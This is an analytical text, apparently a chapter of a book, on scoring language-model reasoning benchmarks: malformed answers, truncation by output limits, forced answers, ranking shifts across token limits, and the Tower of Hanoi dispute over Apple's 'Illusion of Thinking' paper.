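They also had a second model judge the responses, since it could score prose that didn't give an answer letter. The judge made its own errors. On general knowledge, the share of responses it rated fully correct was 11 to 24 points below the accuracy measured from answer letters, with the largest gap for the strongest model. On the medical questions, that share was more than 5 points above the letter-based accuracy for the two larger models, because the judge sometimes gave full marks to confident prose that ended in the wrong letter.

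### How format failures can look like a reasoning limit

Larger puzzles need longer answers, which give the model more chances to make a notation mistake. A model might solve 80% of puzzles at every size, while its share of malformed answers rises from 5% on small puzzles to 15% on medium and 40% on large ones. If malformed answers score zero but are as likely as readable ones to contain a correct solution, its measured accuracy falls from 76% to 68% to 48%. It then fails on large puzzles under a 50% accuracy threshold, although its reasoning is just as good there.

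*Rewarding Novel Deductions*, published in September 2026, includes figures that can be used to check how much of a real decline comes from formatting. Its training method uses a solver to reward a model for each valid deduction that adds something new. The error analysis covers one of the trained models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 700 of ZebraLogic's puzzles and sorts its failures into five categories.

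| Group | Puzzles | Solved | Missing output | Header mismatch | Format failure | Solver-consistent | Solver-inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 224 | 205 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Medium | 196 | 174 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Large | 138 | 108 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| X-Large | 142 | 29 | 17 | 22 | 9 | 56 | 18 |

"Missing output" means the program found no usable answer. The study says these failures do not come from reasoning, but a missing answer can't establish that, because the model may have been stuck or may have run out of tokens.

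A header mismatch is a wrong column name. In the printed example, the model wrote "Sport" where the program required "FavoriteSport". This is a notation error, and accepting a short list of alternative names would fix it.

In the example of a format failure, the header has seven fields, one for the house number and six for attributes, but each row has only six values. The model left out one attribute in every row, and the evaluation matched no cells, although up to five-sixths of them could have been right. The prompt lists the values that belong to each attribute, so a more careful program could have put the remaining values in the right columns and given credit for any that were correct. The puzzle would still have counted as unsolved.

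The two solver categories contain readable but wrong answers. The solver-consistent group is the largest, and its name is misleading. In the example, Eric in house 1 and Arnold in house 2 both have a colonial house and lilies, although each value can belong to only one house. A solver that tested this grid against the rules would reject it. The study defines consistency by the formal statements in the model's reasoning, so the solver probably accepted those statements without testing the finished grid.

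The failure categories for X-Large puzzles add up to 122, but the model failed 113 of those puzzles. The difference of nine matches the number of format failures, so the study probably counted those nine twice. Between 39 and 48 of the 142 X-Large responses were malformed, or 27 to 34%, depending on which other category includes the nine. The share was 5% for Small puzzles, 8% for Medium and 7% for Large.

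Formatting errors therefore make the decline look steeper, but they don't explain most of it. Excluding malformed responses raises whole-solution accuracy from 92% to 97% on Small puzzles, from 89% to 96% on Medium, from 78% to 84% on Large, and from 20% to about 30% on X-Large. The drop from Small to Medium shrinks from three points to one, but accuracy still falls sharply on X-Large. Even if all 22 X-Large answers with a wrong header had been otherwise correct, the model would have solved only 36% of that group.

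Header mismatches rise more steadily than the other malformed categories, from 0.4% of Small puzzles to 2%, 6% and 15% in the larger groups. Larger puzzles have more column names to copy, but this explains only part of the rise, because an X-Large puzzle has only about one and a half times as many attributes as a Small one. The model may also lose track of the exact names during longer reasoning, but the counts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

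### Format as a separate ability

There is a good case for scoring malformed output as zero. Many applications pass a language model's output directly to another program, which may stop working if a field has the wrong name. A developer choosing a model for such an application needs to know how often the model will return a usable answer, and the strict score of 60% in the example above measures that.

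The case against counting malformed output as wrong is that a reasoning benchmark should measure reasoning, and a model can reason well but follow formatting instructions poorly, or the reverse. Srivastava and colleagues report a score for following instructions alongside accuracy. Their prompts ask for little besides the calculation and a boxed answer, so this score probably reflects mostly whether the model boxed its answer. Mistral-7B scored 96% on instructions and 28% on accuracy, while Qwen3-8B scored 92% on instructions and 82% on accuracy.

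A very low score can be hard to interpret without a separate rate for format failures. *LogicGame* (Gui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 304 rule-based puzzles in Chinese and in English translation. Each model had to return JSON containing its answer and a list of its steps, and the main score required both to match the reference. Llama-3-8B got 3.6% on the Chinese version and 0% on the English one, failing even the easiest puzzles, although Meta had trained it mostly on English text. A recurring fault in its JSON would explain this better than a loss of reasoning ability in English, but so would steps written in a different style, and the combined score doesn't show which occurred.

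Counting missing answers, as EvalScope does, can help explain cell scores below chance. Publishing the strict score, the repaired score and the number of malformed responses would let readers calculate the score with those responses excluded.

A demanding format may also affect the reasoning itself, which no parser can repair. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* compares two prompts on four models. With one, the model reasons in ordinary language; with the other, it must alternate between ordinary sentences and formal statements. On the house puzzles, the second prompt also requires a single JSON object with exactly five fields, including a formal translation of every clue. The table gives whole-solution accuracy. The last two columns show the results after training that rewarded only correct and readable answers, without the solver's rewards for individual deductions.

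| Model | House puzzles, ordinary (%) | House puzzles, structured (%) | Knights and Knaves, ordinary (%) | Knights and Knaves, structured (%) | Knights and Knaves after training, ordinary (%) | Knights and Knaves after training, structured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.1 | 31.9 | 53.3 | 18.7 | 68.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0 | 17.0 | 55.3 | 33.1 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 7.1 | 18.7 | 57.9 | 36.4 | 72.9 | 81.4 |
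| Qwen3-8B | 47.4 | 50.4 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 74.3 | 77.1 |

Before training, the structured prompt helped three of the four models on the house puzzles and hurt all four on Knights and Knaves. The prompts differ in much more than layout, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of JSON. Writing clues as formulas may help a model keep track of houses but make it worse at working out who is lying.

Unreadable answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop on Knights and Knaves, at least for the two larger models. Phi-4-reasoning solved 21 percentage points fewer puzzles with the structured prompt, but the share of characters it identified correctly rose slightly, from 68.1% to 68.8%. For Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 68.5% to 72.1%. An unreadable reply would normally score zero on both measures. These models seem to have given more answers that were readable but wrong about some characters.

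After training on 300 puzzles, all four models did better on Knights and Knaves with the structured prompt than with the ordinary one. Training improved their puzzle-solving as well as their formatting, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But the drop of 6 to 35 points before training was evidently not inherent to structured output, and a benchmark that imposes an unfamiliar format partly measures how much practice a model has had with it.

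## Scoring answers cut off by an output limit

A truncated response is harder to score than a malformed one because nobody knows what the model would have written next. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B hit the output limit on 27% of the house puzzles but got 96% of the finished ones right. Its accuracy is about 70% if a benchmark counts truncated responses as wrong, and 96% if it excludes them.

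### Detecting truncation

The simplest way to detect truncation is to check the recorded stop reason. Anthropic labels a response that hit the limit "max_tokens". Another common label is "length", with "stop" for a response that the model ended itself. If the labels have been lost, response length is a fair substitute. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, suggest treating a response as finished if it used less than 95% of the limit.

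A time limit can also interrupt a response. Sharma's team stopped each attempt after 600 seconds when testing models on Puzzling Stack Exchange. An attempt that runs out of time may appear in the results only as an error, so the team lists the number of errors in every table.

Stop reasons don't identify every incomplete response. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a study of how further training can damage a reasoning model, counted responses that broke off before the reasoning was complete. In one test of Olmo-3-7B on chemistry questions, 41.8% of responses broke off, nearly all of them at the 32,768-token limit. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 78.9% broke off, but none had reached the limit. The model had generated the token that ends a response while still reasoning. A higher limit might have helped with the chemistry questions but would not have helped with the maths problems,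 so a scorer should count those maths responses as malformed, not truncated.

A model may also write a shorter answer than the puzzle requires without reaching the output limit. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses a puzzle in which the model finds a path across an n×n grid and redraws the grid after every move. Each drawing has n rows of 2n characters, and the shortest path has 2n moves, so a full solution takes about 4n³ tokens. For the largest grid tested, 12×12, that is about 7,000 tokens, which is within the output limit of every model in the study. If a model draws a few moves at that size and summarises the rest, the limit did not cut off its answer, although the expected length may have influenced it. The stop reason will show a normal ending, and the scorer should treat the answer as finished but incomplete.

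### One limit for reasoning and answer

One limit usually covers both the reasoning and the answer, so long reasoning can leave no room for an answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning on and a 256-token limit. Every response hit the limit, and on average the reasoning used all 256 tokens, leaving none for the answer. Measured accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program sometimes found the right number in the reasoning.

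Limits this low often come from older test scripts. Another book by Verma, *What Broke & Why* (2026), warns against copying a limit from a test of models that answer directly, because a model that reasons first may need many times more tokens.

The same limit can also restrict some models more than others. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, began with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and three of the six pilot responses hit it. But Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent produced more than 20,000 tokens on some questions and still finished, because its reasoning did not count towards the limit.

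### Separating the limit from the reasoning

Nie and colleagues split a model's accuracy into two parts. If F(b) is the share of responses that finish within a limit of b tokens, then

accuracy at b = F(b) × A + (1 − F(b)) × T,

where A is the accuracy among finished responses and T is the accuracy among truncated ones. This is simply a weighted average, as they acknowledge, but it shows which quantities a benchmark author needs to measure.

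The main example uses GSM8K, so it is evidence about maths problems rather than puzzles. With reasoning on and a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its responses, and 99.0% of those were correct. The other 62.6% were cut off, but 31.8% of those were still marked correct because the scoring program accepted any answer it could find in the unfinished text and used the last number if it found nothing better. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%.

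With reasoning off, the same model scored 93.1% at the same limit and used 152 tokens on average. The breakdown shows that with reasoning on, the model was almost always right when it finished, and that the main problem was the limit. Without the breakdown, the two totals would suggest that reasoning makes the model worse at maths.

Raising the limit increases F(b), but it can also change A, because the problems that take longest are often the ones a model is more likely to get wrong. At 2,048 tokens, the reasoning mode had only caught up with the direct mode, at roughly 93%. If accuracy among finished responses had stayed at 99.0%, the reasoning mode's overall accuracy would have approached 99% as more responses finished.

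For puzzles, the formula connects the output limit to the failure threshold. If a model solves every puzzle it finishes and gets no credit for truncated responses, its whole-solution accuracy is exactly F(b). That accuracy falls below 50% at the puzzle size where the model's median response would exceed the limit, even if the model could have solved every puzzle with more tokens.

### How the limit sets the largest size

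Suppose a puzzle of size n always takes 500 × 2^n tokens, and the model makes no mistakes. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the largest puzzle it can finish is size 6. Doubling the limit to 64,000 raises that to size 7. If the puzzle instead takes 500 × n² tokens, doubling the limit raises the largest size from 8 to 11. The table also includes the 4n³ tokens needed to write out a solution to the path puzzle, without any reasoning.

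| Tokens needed | Largest size at 32,000 | Largest size at 64,000 | Largest size at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 2^n | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 500 × n² | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| 4n³ | 20 | 25 | 31 |

When the number of tokens needed doubles with each one-step increase in puzzle size, as it roughly does for the written moves of the Tower of Hanoi, even a large change in the token limit barely changes the largest size the model is reported to solve. Quadrupling the limit raises that size only from 6 to 8. A researcher who tried both limits might conclude that the model's reasoning fails at about that size, although the token limit is the only constraint in this example.

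Real models use tokens less predictably. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, tested five models on 12 generated problems, such as sorting a list or finding numbers that add up to a target, with lists of 10 to 100 items. The amount the models wrote correlated only weakly with the time a computer needs for each problem in the worst case (the rank correlation was between 0.01 and 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement). One model used more tokens on sorting, which is easy for a computer, than on some much harder problems, probably because it had to write out long lists. On another problem, accuracy with 10,000 tokens did not fall steadily as the lists grew. A benchmark author therefore has to measure response lengths at each size rather than rely on a formula.

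### Counting truncated responses as wrong or excluding them

The GSM8K responses at 512 tokens show how much the scoring policy can matter.

| Policy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Count every truncated response as wrong | 37.0 |
| Accept answers found in the unfinished text | 56.9 |
| Exclude truncated responses | 99.0 |

When truncated responses are counted as wrong, the score measures how often the model gives a correct answer within the limit. It provides little evidence of what the model could do with more tokens.

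Excluding cut-off answers gives completed-only accuracy, which usually overestimates the model's accuracy on the whole set because, as with malformed output, the hard puzzles tend to drop out of the average. Sharma and colleagues warn of the same bias when a benchmark leaves out attempts that ran out of time, and they expect it to favour slow models most.

Excluding cut-off answers from the score can hide the puzzle size at which a model starts to fail. Suppose a model finishes 38 of 40 small puzzles and 4 of 40 large ones, and every finished answer is correct. Its accuracy on finished answers is 100% at both sizes, but it solved only 10% of the large puzzles.

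Exclusion also means each model's score covers a different set of questions. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of text formatting rather than puzzles, excluded every response that hit its limit of 7,168 tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lost no responses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 12% and an even wordier model lost 19%. Some of the Gemini responses hit the limit because the model was repeating a single character, so excluding them removed real failures from its score.

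### Rankings that change with the limit

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, August 2026) directly tests how the output limit affects comparisons between models. It evaluates four open models on three benchmarks at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths problems, MATH-500 has 500 competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. None of these benchmarks contains puzzles.

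They analysed the results in three ways:

- on all items, counting truncated responses as wrong;
- on the items that each model completed, which is completed-only accuracy;
- on the items that all four models completed.

The table shows the leading model on all items.

| Limit (tokens) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama-3.3-70B, 62.4% | Llama-3.3-70B, 21.3% | Llama-3-8B, 7.1% |
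| 512 | GPT-OSS-20B, 79.2% | Llama-3.3-70B, 49.4% | Llama-3-8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS-20B, 92.3% | Llama-3.3-70B, 63.3% | Llama-3.3-70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS-20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS-20B, 70.8% | GPT-OSS-20B, 51.0% |

The leader changes on every benchmark, but some of these leads are small. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS's leads on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond were not statistically significant. The evidence for the change on GSM8K is much stronger.

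Llama-3-8B has a significant lead on GPQA-Diamond at 512 tokens, but its score of 21.2% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the lead is not evidence of better science knowledge. The larger models scored even lower, probably because the limit cut off their answers.

At 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B still hit the limit on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, while Llama-3.3-70B did so on 0.5%. The third analysis removes these differences in completion rate by comparing all four models on the same completed items. GPT-OSS still led on GSM8K, but Qwen took the lead on MATH-500 with 86.7%, so GPT-OSS had ranked first across all MATH-500 items because it finished more often.

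The items that all four models completed are also easier than average. On GPQA-Diamond, only 71 of the 198 questions remained, and GPT-OSS got 85.9% of them right, compared with 51.0% of the full set. Part of that difference comes from its truncated responses, which count as wrong in the full set, but the analysis also keeps only questions that the wordiest model could finish in 4,096 tokens. Using only these questions makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do on the whole benchmark.

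Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that models sometimes lost a correct answer when the output limit was higher, even when both responses had finished. They attribute this to overthinking, but small differences between runs are a more likely cause. They used settings meant to remove randomness, and an output limit normally only stops the text, so a response that finished within 512 tokens should have been identical with a limit of 4,096. In Verma's tests, though, changing one internal component of the software that ran the model altered its text on 39 to 55% of prompts.

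### Forcing an answer

A benchmark can stop the reasoning at the limit and ask the model for its best answer, instead of scoring the unfinished text. Nie and colleagues give this answer its own token allowance, so the reasoning can't use it up. On MATH-500, their method scored 74.0% with up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, compared with 71.0% when reasoning and answer shared that limit. Part of the gain may come from letting the model first try to answer without reasoning, which their method also does.

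Unfinished reasoning can also make a model's answers less accurate than no reasoning at all. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested four models on problems from AIME, an American maths competition for school students. A Gemini model got 67% right with no reasoning, but only 17% when its reasoning was cut short.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, measured forced answers on a larger scale, with seven models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. If a model finished within the limit, they kept its answer; otherwise, they made it choose an option. The costs in the table are estimates that include the reasoning and the forced answer.

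| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Cost compared with full reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 22.2 |
| 1,500 | 71.7 | 38.3 |
| 4,000 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| 16,000 | 76.8 | 88.3 |
| Full reasoning | 76.9 | 100 |

Forced answers came within two percentage points of full reasoning at little more than half the cost. Puzzle benchmarks are unlikely to show the same result. These models got more than half the questions right without reasoning, and even a random choice among a few options is sometimes correct. A model forced to fill in a 6×6 house puzzle halfway through its deductions would almost certainly get some cells wrong, so it would score zero on the whole solution, although it might do well on cell accuracy.

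The model that gives the forced answer also affects the score. Wang and colleagues showed about the last 1,000 tokens of unfinished reasoning to Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing anything. With 1,500 tokens of reasoning, Jev's choices raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%. But Jev scored 68.0% without seeing any reasoning, so some of that accuracy comes from its own knowledge. A benchmark meant to measure one model's reasoning should have that same model give the answer.

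Comparing many limits with forced answers also takes little compute. Wu and colleagues generated one long response per problem, cut it at various points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, and asked for an answer each time. Because the scores at different limits come from the same reasoning, differences between separate runs can't affect the comparison.

### Continuing or starting again

A benchmark author can also give the unfinished text back to the model and let it continue. This keeps the reasoning already done and shows what the model would have written next. But it requires the full text, and most commercial services show users only part of the reasoning or a summary, as Wu and colleagues note.

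Rerunning the puzzle with a higher limit works for any model, but it costs more and may produce different reasoning. Rerunning only the truncated responses gives the model an unfair second attempt, just as retrying malformed responses does. Rerunning the whole set avoids this. After its pilot, *Wrong and More Confident* raised the limit to 32,000 tokens for the full study, which let every model finish.

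### What a higher limit gains

Verma measured the effect of raising a low limit on GSM8K, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning off.

| Limit (tokens) | Truncated (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 99.1 | 4.85 |
| 256 | 59.2 | 51.55 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 92.04 |
| 1,024 | 0.2 | 93.18 |

Doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens added 40 percentage points, and doubling it again added only one. By then almost every response finished, so most of the remaining errors had some other cause.

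Nie and colleagues tested the same model on the same problems, also with reasoning off, and got 87.5% with a 256-token limit. Only 11% of their responses failed to finish, compared with 59% of Verma's. At 512 tokens the two studies agree to within about a point. The gap at 256 tokens most likely arose because the studies' prompts led the model to write answers of different lengths. Two benchmarks can therefore report very different scores for the same model at the same limit if that limit is tight.

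On puzzles, truncation can account for a large share of a model's errors even when it is rare. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*, trained a model to solve puzzles in which a hidden rule changes one eight-bit string into another. The model sees several examples and has to apply the rule to a new string. It solved 1,540 of 1,602 puzzles, or 96.1%. Of its 62 errors, 30 were responses that hit a limit of about 7,500 tokens before giving an answer, and 29 were mistakes in reasoning.

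If all 30 truncated responses had ended in a correct answer, accuracy would have been 98.0%. That is an upper bound, because the model had tried and rejected many possible rules on these puzzles and might not have found the right one. The limit caused nearly half of the errors, which would have been hard to predict from the average response length of only about 5,000 tokens.

A high truncation rate doesn't prove that the limit caused the failures. A model that is stuck repeating a single character, as Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes was in *LatentMD*, will run out of tokens at any limit. Only a test with a higher limit can show how many of the unfinished puzzles a model could solve.

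A limit that is high enough for one set of problems may be too low for another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave several models 32,768 tokens on five benchmarks of maths and multiple-choice questions, none of them puzzles. Every model hit the limit on less than 1% of MATH-500 attempts, but the reasoning models hit it on 8 to 11% of AIME attempts. Olmo-3-Think-7B had the highest AIME rate, 11.4%, but its pooled rate across all five benchmarks was only 1.8%. Pooling results across puzzle sizes can likewise hide truncation on large puzzles, because answers to small ones rarely reach the limit.

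### Reasons to fix a limit

Tokens cost money and take time to generate, so a model that needs 60,000 tokens for a small puzzle may be useless in practice even if it always finds the answer. An output limit caps the cost of very long responses, including those in which the model repeats itself indefinitely. *Wrong and More Confident* argues that a low limit saves no money because providers charge only for the tokens a model generates, but this is true only of responses that would have finished within the limit.

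A fixed limit also makes clear the conditions under which models are compared, like the time allowed in an exam. Guedes de Souza and Panisson distinguish the ability to answer within a budget from the ability to answer given enough tokens, and they consider both worth measuring. A company that limits each request to 8,000 tokens needs to know how well a model performs within that limit, and it can measure this by counting truncated responses as wrong. Claiming that the model cannot reason about larger puzzles requires separate evidence that the limit did not cause its failures.

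Equal limits are fair only if they count the same kinds of output for every model. A model whose reasoning doesn't count towards the limit has a large advantage over one whose reasoning does. Time limits have a similar problem, because a model on a slow server can't write as much in 600 seconds as the same model on a fast one.

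## The dispute over Tower of Hanoi scores

In June 2025, output limits became part of a public argument about whether AI models can reason. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had just published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models falls to near zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) says that the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the paper and that it divided the field. Some readers took it as proof that the models do not reason at all, while others blamed the tests.

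### What Apple tested

The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, Blocks World, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Checker Jumping starts with n red and n blue checkers at opposite ends of a row, with one empty space between them. The checkers have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

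The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The team compared each with a counterpart that answers without long reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. For each puzzle size, they report results from 25 responses per model, each limited to 64,000 tokens. They kept only responses in the requested format and scored them strictly with the simulator.

Accuracy eventually fell to near zero on every puzzle. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though they were still far below the length limit. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about the same size even when the team put the standard recursive method in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out.

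The 25 responses for each size of the Tower of Hanoi are repeated attempts at a single puzzle, so the sample is smaller than it looks. This matters for one of the paper's checks. To see whether random word choice caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next token. R1 then failed at 8 disks. With the usual randomness, it succeeded in 18.2% of attempts at 8 disks and failed at 9. The team concludes that randomness is not the main cause. But a model at temperature zero gives much the same answer every time, so the result at 8 disks is close to a single attempt, and an attempt with an 18% chance of success would usually fail anyway.

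The 18.2% score also can't be a share of 25 responses. It would fit 4 correct out of 22, if the format filter had removed three. The paper's 44.1% for R1 on a four-block puzzle would need at least 34 responses. The sample sizes therefore varied, and without a count of the rejected responses nobody can calculate how much the filter changed the scores.

### Whether the answers fit within the limit

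Lawsen, who says Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of his comment, argued that the apparent collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. In the first version, he assumed that a model writes out the full list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. On that assumption, the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens are enough for only 6 or 7 disks. The models began to fail near that size, so the output limit seemed to explain the result.

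Commenters pointed out that on large puzzles, models instead go more or less straight to the final list. Lawsen corrected the calculation, assuming 10 tokens per move and a single list, and found that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 to 13 disks. The table shows this calculation for individual sizes.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
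| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

Most models had failed before reaching 9 disks, where the answer takes up less than a tenth of the limit. The correction therefore removed the comment's strongest argument. Lawsen partly concedes this when he notes that the collapse comes well before the theoretical limit.

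He was still right about the largest puzzles. No model could have written out a 13-disk solution, so a score of zero there doesn't measure reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 disks when they revised the paper. Even 12 disks may be one too many, because they prompt the model to include the complete list of moves in both its reasoning and its answer, and the two lists together take about 82,000 tokens.

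A later experiment measured truncation directly. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and DeepSeek V3.1 puzzles of up to 8 disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No response hit the limit, and accuracy still collapsed. They ran each test only once, so the exact size at which each model failed could be luck. The absence of truncation is more solid. (They took their estimate of the tokens needed from the superseded version of the comment, but the result doesn't depend on it.)

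### Whether the models chose to stop

After the correction, Lawsen relied on a different explanation, that the models have learned the method but stop early to avoid writing out hundreds of moves. His evidence is a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that the pattern continues, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A scoring program that gives this response a zero counts stopping early for length as a failure to solve the puzzle.

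The quotation shows that models sometimes do this, but it comes from a different set of responses, so it can't show how often this happened in Apple's tests. Shojaee and colleagues reply in the revised paper that the models make wrong moves early on. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 or 50 of 255, depending on the passage. With 10 disks, it comes around move 100 of 1,023. A model that merely stopped would leave a list that is correct up to that point.

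This is a good answer to most of the objection. But a model that has judged the full list to be too long might also write its moves carelessly, which would fit the drop in reasoning near the collapse. The simulator already records how each attempt failed. Counting the lists that contain an illegal move separately from those that only stop short of the goal would show how many failures Lawsen's explanation could cover.

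Because the errors come early, partial credit would also have left the scores low. If a model earns credit for its correct moves before the first error, an 8-disk attempt that goes wrong at move 40 or 50 of 255 scores 15 to 19%, and a 10-disk attempt that goes wrong at move 100 of 1,023 scores about 10%. Measured in moves rather than shares, however, the typical attempt gets about twice as far with 10 disks as with 8.

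### Whether small errors add up

If every move has the same chance of being wrong, R1's 18.2% accuracy at 8 disks is enough to calculate that chance. The accuracy per move is the 255th root of 0.182, or 99.33%, which is an error rate of about 0.67%. The third column of the table shows the accuracy this error rate predicts for other numbers of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate (%) | Accumulating error (%) |
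|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81 | 100 |
| 6 | 63 | 66 | 96 |
| 7 | 127 | 43 | 56 |
| 8 | 255 | 18 | 18 |
| 9 | 511 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1 | 1 |

The prediction agrees with the paper's description of R1 at larger sizes. A model with 3% accuracy at 9 disks has a better than 40% chance of failing all 25 attempts, so it could easily score zero without any special change in its reasoning between 8 and 9 disks.

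The fit is easy to get, however, because one measured score can't determine the error rate precisely. If 18.2% means 4 correct out of 22, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 5% and 40%, and the prediction for 7 disks ranges from about 23% to 63%. Shojaee and colleagues write that models exceed 50% on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of around 100 moves, but they don't say which models. Their statement would be compatible with much of this range.

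The position of the first error gives a better test. If R1 makes an error on 0.67% of moves, its failed attempts at 8 disks should go wrong around move 93 on average, and half of them should go wrong by about move 79. Both figures are later than the typical position of 40 or 50, but the paper gives that position for models in general and has no separate figure for R1, so the comparison proves little.

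For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the paper reports both accuracy and the position of the first error, and the two don't fit a constant error rate. With 10 disks, the model's first error often came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it should solve only 73% of 5-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but its accuracy there was nearly perfect. The first 31 moves of the shortest 10-disk solution are themselves a 5-disk puzzle, because they move the top five disks to another peg. Claude could evidently make those moves reliably on their own, so its errors must become more frequent later in the list of moves, or in larger puzzles generally.

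The last column of the table comes from a theory in which this happens. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested R1 and two Gemini models on repetitive tasks such as reversing a list, usually with 200 attempts at each length. They found that the formula for independent errors fits the data badly. In their account, the model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of the earlier text, is always slightly inaccurate. These inaccuracies add up over the task, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold.

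The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise level and, roughly, the number of different directions in which an answer can go wrong. If the second is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−k/L²),

where L is the length of the task and k depends on the noise. Setting k to about 13,000 reproduces R1's 18.2% at 255 moves. The value 2 is only an illustration, since Raju and Netrapalli fit this parameter separately for each model and task. The curve stays near 100% for short lists and then drops quickly, which is closer to Claude's near-perfect score at 5 disks than any constant error rate that also fits its early errors at 10.

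Raju and Netrapalli count the Tower of Hanoi among the tasks their theory is meant to cover, and they offer the theory as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. The theory matched the measured accuracy well on most of their tasks, but they also report systematic deviations and one task on which it failed completely. A good fit would show that a smooth increase in errors can produce a curve that looks like a collapse, but it wouldn't prove that attention is the cause.

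Accumulating errors would also explain why putting the method in the prompt didn't help. If the models already had the method and failed while carrying it out, supplying it again would change nothing. Shojaee and colleagues found the result surprising, because finding a solution should take more work than following one.

Models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but made more than 100 correct moves with 10. The paper presents this as inconsistent, but it may be due to chance. If the error rate is a constant 1% per move, about 39% of attempts fail before move 50 and 37% get through the first 100 moves, with either number of disks. Two extreme results are therefore not evidence of another cause, though a systematic difference between the two puzzle sizes would be.

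### River Crossing

Lawsen is most clearly right about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for 6 or more pairs. The first version of Apple's paper included such puzzles and scored every answer to them as a failure, so the scores at these sizes were meaningless. Lawsen also says that models received zeros for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he gives no example of such a response.

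Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible sizes and replied that the models had already failed at much smaller sizes. With 3 pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by move 4. The length of the solution can't explain this, because at an error rate of 1% per move, roughly what its Tower of Hanoi errors suggest, Claude would get all 11 moves right about 90% of the time.

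In one transcript in the paper, Claude made a different kind of mistake on the version with only 2 pairs. It rejected several legal positions because it lost track of who was on which bank. It then missed a violation on the third crossing, which left one actor with the other's agent, and said the solution met all the requirements. A rule checker would reject this answer, as would a comparison with a stored solution. Scoring that credits progress before the first error would give it two moves out of five.

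Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples with more than 2 pairs, so the models may have had little to learn from. That is plausible but untested, and the failure was not general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, with 10 attempts at each. It had little trouble with 2 or 3 pairs and a boat for two, including the size Claude had failed to solve. It did worst with 4 and 5 pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs.

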